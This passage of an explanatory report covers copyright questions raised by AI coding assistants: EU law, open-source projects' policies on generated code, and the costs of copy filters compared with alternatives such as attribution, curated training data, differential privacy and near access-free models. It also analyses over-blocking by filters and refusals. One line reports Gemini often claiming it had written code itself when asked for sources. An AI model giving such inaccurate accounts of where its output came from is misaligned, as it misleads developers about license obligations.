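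European law has no harmonized rule specifically for AI-generated works. In a 2024 questionnaire, most EU member states agreed that existing principles were adequate. They considered works made entirely by a language model ineligible for copyright, but thought a partly generated work could qualify if the human creative contribution was significant. The FSFE treats the UK and Ireland as exceptions.

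According to FSFE, prompts alone are not enough for copyright, because a person who supplies only an idea leaves the expression to the model. Blanchard went beyond prompting by directing the design and reviewing all the output, but he did not write the code by hand, so it is uncertain how much of version 7 he could own. Switching to 0BSD made the question less important, since that license places almost no conditions on users.

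The problem is more serious for copyleft. Suppose an agent had written all of Larksort, the invented sorting library, from a short prompt. Its publisher could still include the GPL with the code, but the payroll company could probably ignore the license because the publisher would have no copyright to enforce. If a person had written half the library, the license could still protect that half.

Code that has no copyright of its own can still infringe someone else's. If the agent had copied a routine from an older program, the routine's author would keep their rights, whatever license the publisher chose. tuananh describes a related problem for chardet. If version 7 derives from the old code, the LGPL applies. If it is new but has no human author, Blanchard may not have been able to put it under the MIT license.

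### What open-source projects accept

Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The best-known certificate is the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the Linux kernel adopted in 2004. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they wrote it, based it on earlier work under a suitable license, or received it from someone who had certified it.

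Contributors find it harder to make that statement honestly about generated code, because they usually don't know whether the assistant copied it. If some lines turn out to come from Larksort, the sign-off shows who submitted them but does not make them lawful.

Several projects responded by refusing generated code:

- Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns.
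- NetBSD, an operating system, has presumed since May 2024 that generated code is "tainted". Developers need written approval from its core team before adding any.
- QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, adopted a policy in 2025 of declining such contributions, because it doubted that contributors could make the required certification.

Asahi Linux forbids contributions made with language models and gives one warning before a permanent ban. Its policy discusses "illegal output" and the data used to train the models. The ban on generated code could also strengthen the project's move to the GPL, because human authors have a clearer copyright to enforce. A commenter in the Fedora thread said OpenBSD refuses to redistribute generated code while its license is in doubt. These projects may have revised their rules since.

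A ban on AI-generated code is hard to enforce if a contributor does not admit to using AI. It also excludes code that does not copy anyone's work. But a small project may prefer losing that code to investigating where every line came from.

The Linux kernel project accepts generated code if contributors name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line and a person signs off on the change. This disclosure helps maintainers decide what to review closely, but the name of a model does not reveal which program a passage came from. *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets* (Ellie, 2026), posted on the kernel's mailing list, objects to including any generated code.

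Kernel developers have also discussed rewrites of the kernel itself. Brauner (2026), in *LLM based rewrites*, called the use of AI to relicense projects worrying and asked whether the Linux Foundation was following it. Hansen (2026) replied that anyone who rewrote the kernel under a permissive license would start with a gigantic program and almost nobody to work on it. This obstacle is smaller for a library like chardet, which one person can maintain.

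The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has reviewed whether the terms of individual AI tools restrict generated code in ways that conflict with open source. In its draft dated August 2026 (ASF, 2026), the standard plans for Copilot, Claude and Cursor pass. DeepSeek's hosted service passes if contributors label the output they publish. The foundation tells contributors not to use output from Windsurf's Free, Pro and Teams plans without asking first, partly because Windsurf's terms restrict competing products.

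These ratings do not measure the risk of copying. The draft puts StarCoder2 in its most restrictive category because of the model's license, although the model reproduced no copyleft functions in tests by Xu and colleagues. Copilot passes even though it can suggest GPL code. A contributor therefore needs to check both the tool's terms and the code it generates.

### How much demand for caution there is

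In the three rewriting cases, some developers objected to the use of AI to avoid a license. Pilgrim wanted chardet to keep the LGPL, and Asahi changed its own license. These objections were not requests for stronger filters. A filter that compares text would probably have let all three projects through, since they involved rewritten code or programs with no public source to match.

To stop such projects, a model would have to judge what the user intended. Claude could have asked Blanchard whether he planned to change the license, and a warning at that point would barely have inconvenienced him. A general refusal to rewrite copyleft code would have done more harm, because it would have blocked a faster chardet that stayed under the LGPL, as well as the rewrite that Fontana considered probably lawful.

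The cases are also weak evidence of how often this happens, because they attracted attention for unusual reasons. Chardet is widely used, its original author returned after 15 years to object, and Blanchard published his plans. Someone who quietly rewrote an obscure library for a closed product would leave much less evidence. A rewrite that kept its original license would rarely make the news either, so the published cases leave out many uses of AI that nobody minds.

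Beasley expected more disputes like the one over chardet, and Prakash expected more projects to follow Asahi, which he believed was the first major project to adopt copyleft because of AI-assisted copying. Neither had figures to support these predictions. Distributors' decisions are somewhat better evidence of demand for caution than complaints are, because distributors give something up. Yocto, for example, went without a faster version of chardet to avoid a license dispute, but it had an older version that still worked.

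## Alternatives to blocking and what they cost

Most code that matches public code is ordinary, so a filter that blocks every match stops far more harmless suggestions than real copies. Vendors have not published the figures needed to calculate how many more, but invented figures can illustrate the trade-off.

### False blocks per catch

Assume that:

- An assistant makes 1,000,000 suggestions.
- 1% of them match public code, which is GitHub's upper limit for Copilot's inline suggestions.
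- 5% of the matches are distinctive licensed code that the user is not entitled to copy. This figure is a guess.

Blocking all 10,000 matches stops 500 real problems and 9,500 harmless suggestions, or 19 false blocks per catch. The 1% has no effect on this ratio. If only 0.1% of suggestions matched, the filter would stop 50 real problems and 950 harmless suggestions, which is still 19 to one. The ratio depends on the share of matches that are real problems:

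| Real problems as a share of matches | Real problems blocked | Harmless suggestions blocked | False blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 19 |
| 17% | 1,700 | 8,300 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

The 17% is the share of recitations among the flagged suggestions in GitHub's 2021 study, so it is probably too high for real problems.

A vendor can also change the minimum length of a match. A longer minimum lets more ordinary code through, but also more short copies. Suppose the million suggestions contain 600 real problems, and the filter performs as follows (all of these figures are invented):

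| Minimum match | Suggestions blocked | Real problems caught | Real problems missed | False blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 characters | 40,000 | 580 | 20 | 68 |
| 150 characters | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 19 |
| 300 characters | 2,500 | 350 | 250 | 6 |
| 600 characters | 500 | 150 | 450 | 2 |

The last column makes a stricter filter look less disruptive than it is. Lowering the minimum from 300 characters to 150 catches 150 more real problems but blocks 7,350 more harmless suggestions, or 49 for each additional problem caught. Lowering it further to 75 characters blocks 374 more harmless suggestions for each additional problem caught.

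Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. A false block that wastes one minute of a developer's time costs $1.67 at $100 an hour. If a missed copy has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 million claim, its expected cost is $100, or about 60 false blocks, and 150 characters is the best of the four settings. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost falls to $10, or about six false blocks, and 600 characters is best.

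To choose a sensible minimum match length, a vendor needs to know how many matches of each length are real problems, how many copies the filter misses, and how much harm comes from missing a copy or blocking a harmless match. It could estimate the first by having people sort a sample of matches, as GitHub did. The harm from a missed copy is much harder to estimate.

### Showing where the code may have come from

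Copilot's code referencing looks for matches only in public GitHub repositories, while the tool described in *CodeGenLink* searches the wider web. After Copilot writes code, the tool uses a language model with web access to find related pages, extracts the code on them and compares it with Copilot's version. The developer sees only the pages that score above a chosen similarity threshold, along with a possible license for each.

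The researchers tried the tool on 201 Java and Python tasks and checked the links by hand. On about half of the tasks, raising the threshold for one similarity measure from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the share of correct links from 58% to 81%. With a stricter measure, which looks for cloned passages, the share rose from 88% to 100%. Higher thresholds also hide more links, and the researchers could not tell how many of the hidden links pointed to true sources, because nobody has a complete list of sources for generated code.

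The tool found a license for 240 of 541 links and got 223 of them right. Some of the mistakes came from treating a web page's license as the license of the code on it. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials that did not clearly state a license.

Some assistants provide links themselves, with mixed results. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini and Bing CoPilot, a Microsoft search assistant separate from GitHub's product. The researchers used programming tasks that already had a solution online and excluded trivial answers. Bing CoPilot gave at least one link to similar code for 115 of 175 tasks, but Gemini did so for only 11 of 173. (The abstract gives 28% for Gemini, which does not fit the detailed results.) Several of Bing CoPilot's links went to Getty Images, a photo agency. When the researchers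 asked Gemini for its sources, it often replied that it had written the code itself. The tests date from 2024 or earlier, so current assistants may do better.

Attribution avoids false blocks because the developer gets the code either way. It prevents infringement only if the developer follows the link, works out which license applies and complies with it. Neither study tested whether developers do this. An agent that writes hundreds of files could also produce more links than anyone would read.

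### Training only on permissively licensed code

A vendor can instead try to keep copyleft code out of its model's training data. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, did this with The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed code released in 2022. In early 2023 it used The Stack to train the StarCoder model.

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that StarCoder matched or beat an older OpenAI model on a range of coding tests. The license restriction on its training data therefore didn't prevent BigCode from making a competitive model at the time. BigCode selected The Stack's 6.4 terabytes of code from 102 terabytes, but removing duplicates and large files accounted for some of that reduction. The card doesn't compare StarCoder with a version trained without the license restriction, which would have shown how much the restriction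 reduced the model's ability.

This approach depends on accurate license labels. If someone copies a GPL library into their own repository and adds an MIT license file, software that checks the repository's license will label the code as MIT. Hughes and colleagues do not give an error rate for their license detection. Bifolco and colleagues cite a study in which Katzy and colleagues found license inconsistencies in every training dataset they examined, even though the datasets' creators had selected code by repository license.

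BigCode also let developers withdraw their code, and 44 people had done so by the time it prepared StarCoder's training data. However, a withdrawal did not remove copies in other people's repositories.

Permissive licenses usually still require a notice. Hughes and colleagues say BigCode kept only code whose licenses had no attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that StarCoder's users would credit the right authors. Yet The Stack's terms require users to follow attribution clauses where they apply, and BigCode released a search tool to help StarCoder's users find matches and comply with their licenses.

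Training only on permissively licensed code mainly reduces the copying of copyleft code, as Xu and colleagues' results for the later StarCoder2 suggest. The vendor does most of the work, but developers may get a less capable model and still have to deal with license notices. This approach causes no false blocks unless the vendor also adds a filter.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one training example. Imagine training a model with Larksort's routine in the data, and then again without it. Training involves random choices, so either process could produce many different models. It is differentially private if, for any set *S* of possible models,

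Pr(result is in *S*, with the example) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result is in *S*, without it) + δ

and the same is true with the two cases swapped. Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and a lower ε gives a stronger guarantee. If δ is negligible, adding the example can raise a probability by at most about 11% when ε is 0.1, and at most 2.7-fold when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000-fold, which is a very weak guarantee. Developers achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the model's weights and adding random noise to the changes.

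The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If ten examples contain the routine, an ε of 1 protects it only as well as an ε of 10 protects a single example. All the recitations in GitHub's 2021 study matched code in at least ten files.

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, further trained six code models on 25 recent Python repositories, with and without differential privacy. They prompted the models with the first half of 3,000 snippets from those repositories. A snippet counted as memorized if one of five outputs reproduced the second half exactly or almost exactly, and the model could not do this before the further training.

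Even at an ε of 10, memorization of license text fell by about 70%, and memorization of import statements, which load other code, fell by almost 100%. Memorization of control flow, such as loops and conditions, fell by only about 20%. Control flow is more likely than a list of imports to contain an author's own expression, so the method was least effective on the code that copyright owners might care about most. The result for license text is uncertain because only about 21 of the snippets were licenses.

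Catal and colleagues found no significant loss of coding ability on 164 general problems or on 45 problems based on the training repositories. But with only six models, their statistical test could show a significant difference only if all six changed in the same direction, so they could easily have missed a modest loss. At the two stricter settings, the models became significantly worse at predicting new code from the same repositories.

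Differential privacy can reduce copying without blocking anything, and the vendor does the extra work. But a model that has memorized less license text may also make more mistakes when a developer asks for a license. The study did not test training a large model from scratch. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) consider that this requires too much computation.

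### Avoiding long matches while writing

Software can also change a model's choice of words before a long match forms. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) studies a method called MemFree, which stores sequences of training text in a Bloom filter, a compact table that is quick to search. If the model's next token would complete a stored sequence, MemFree makes the model choose another. A Bloom filter never misses a stored sequence, but it occasionally reports one that is not there, so MemFree sometimes changes original code too.

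The developer gets a complete answer instead of an error, but the answer may be worse, as it was with the similar filter that Yu and colleagues built. License files would be a particular problem because the model would have to change their wording. A developer might not notice the change, while an error message is obvious.

Match-avoiding decoding also stops only exact copies, so copied code with a renamed variable can get through. It reduces verbatim copying, and in some cases where a filter would have wrongly blocked code, it produces altered code that the developer has to check.

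### Near access-freeness

Text comparison can't show whether a model would have written the same code without seeing the original. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a formal guarantee around that question. For each copyrighted work *C*, let safe_C be a model trained without access to *C*. In the strictest version of their definition, a model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every work *C*, prompt *x* and output *y* that *p* can produce,

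log₂ [ *p*(*y* | *x*) ÷ safe_C(*y* | *x*) ] ≤ *k*

So *p* is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to write something similar to *C*. Suppose the safe model has a one in a billion chance of writing something close to Larksort's 40 lines. If *k* is 1, the chance for *p* is at most two in a billion. If *k* is 20, it could be as high as about one in 1,000. But the safe model would often write an ordinary three-line loop, so *p* may write it too, even if the loop matches someone's project.

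One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in two and train a model on each half. In this example, only Model A's half contains Larksort, and only Model B's half contains another author's sorting routine. A developer asks both models for a sorting function:

| Output | Model A | Model B | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larksort's routine | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
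| The other author's routine | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| One ordinary version | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Another ordinary version | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The combined model takes the lower probability for each output and scales the results up so they total 100%. It never writes either memorized routine. The ordinary versions become twice as likely, so *k* is log₂ 2, or 1.

If both halves contain Larksort, both models may memorize it and the combined model can still copy it. When up to *m* training examples may contain the same work, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into *m* + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks it. Most of GitHub's recitations appeared in more than a hundred files, so protecting such code would take more than a hundred models, unless the vendor first put all the copies in the same part. The same weakness is useful for license files, because both halves would include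 the GPL and the combined model could still write it.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still allow verbatim copying. The limit applies to each response separately, so a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct the training data a little at a time. Coding agents may call a model hundreds of times in one task, which makes a per-response limit less reassuring.

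Cohen also shows that the combined model can fail on a single prompt. Suppose Model A always answers a certain request with Larksort's routine, while Model B has a one in a billion chance of writing it. The lower of the two probabilities is one in a billion for the routine and zero for everything else, so after scaling, the combined model writes the routine every time. For that prompt *k* is about 30, and 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, so the limit on the chance of copying is 100%. Cohen's proof relies on a training method designed to produce this failure, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still offer useful protection in practice.

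There are legal objections to such guarantees too. Cohen cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that people who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Elkin-Koren and colleagues, whom Cohen also cites, object that the guarantees can restrict lawful uses, such as copying from the public domain, and can fail when many works contain the same protected passage. The definition also ignores whether the user has a license.

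Vyas and colleagues tested their methods on images and web text, and Abad and colleagues later tried a related method on code. It combines two models one token at a time and gives less weight to whichever has had more influence on the text so far. To test it, they overtrained StarCoder models on 3,000 examples each until, in the worst cases, the models copied about 1,400 characters in a row. Across their text and code experiments, the method reduced copying more than 25-fold, and they report no loss of quality.

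A vendor may not need to train two large models. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a strong model with a weaker one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It limits how far the strong model's token choices can move the output away from what the weaker model would write. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens, and the allowance starts smaller if the prompt looks memorized. Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong and weak models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, generating text took about 1.1 times as much computation.

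He and colleagues measured copying on excerpts from 16 novels, so the result may not apply to code. A version for programmers would need a weaker model trained on permissively licensed code. The combined model could then copy that code fairly freely, and developers would again have to find the missing notices.

These methods reduce copying and still give the developer an answer, but the vendor bears the expense. None of the three studies that built models with these methods tested them in a coding agent working through a whole project.

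### Fetching text instead of writing it

Instead of generating the text of a license file, an agent can run a command that copies it from the license's official website or from a folder installed with the coding tool. The model then outputs only a short command, so an output filter should have nothing to match, and the wording in the file is exact.

In the case mccoyb reported, a stored copy would have avoided both the failed download and the block. The tool's maker would have to collect a few dozen common licenses, but they rarely change, so updating them would take little work.

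Fetching a license file instead of generating it reduces false blocks without increasing the risk of infringement. There seem to be no published tests of how reliably agents fetch these files. An agent could still pick the wrong version of the GPL, or trigger the filter later by printing the finished file in its reply.

Similarly, if a developer wants Larksort's routine, an agent can fetch it by installing Larksort with a package manager, a program that downloads libraries and records which ones a project uses. The payroll company would still have to meet the GPL's conditions or choose another library. But Larksort would appear by name in the project's list of dependencies, where an ordinary license check could find it before the program shipped.
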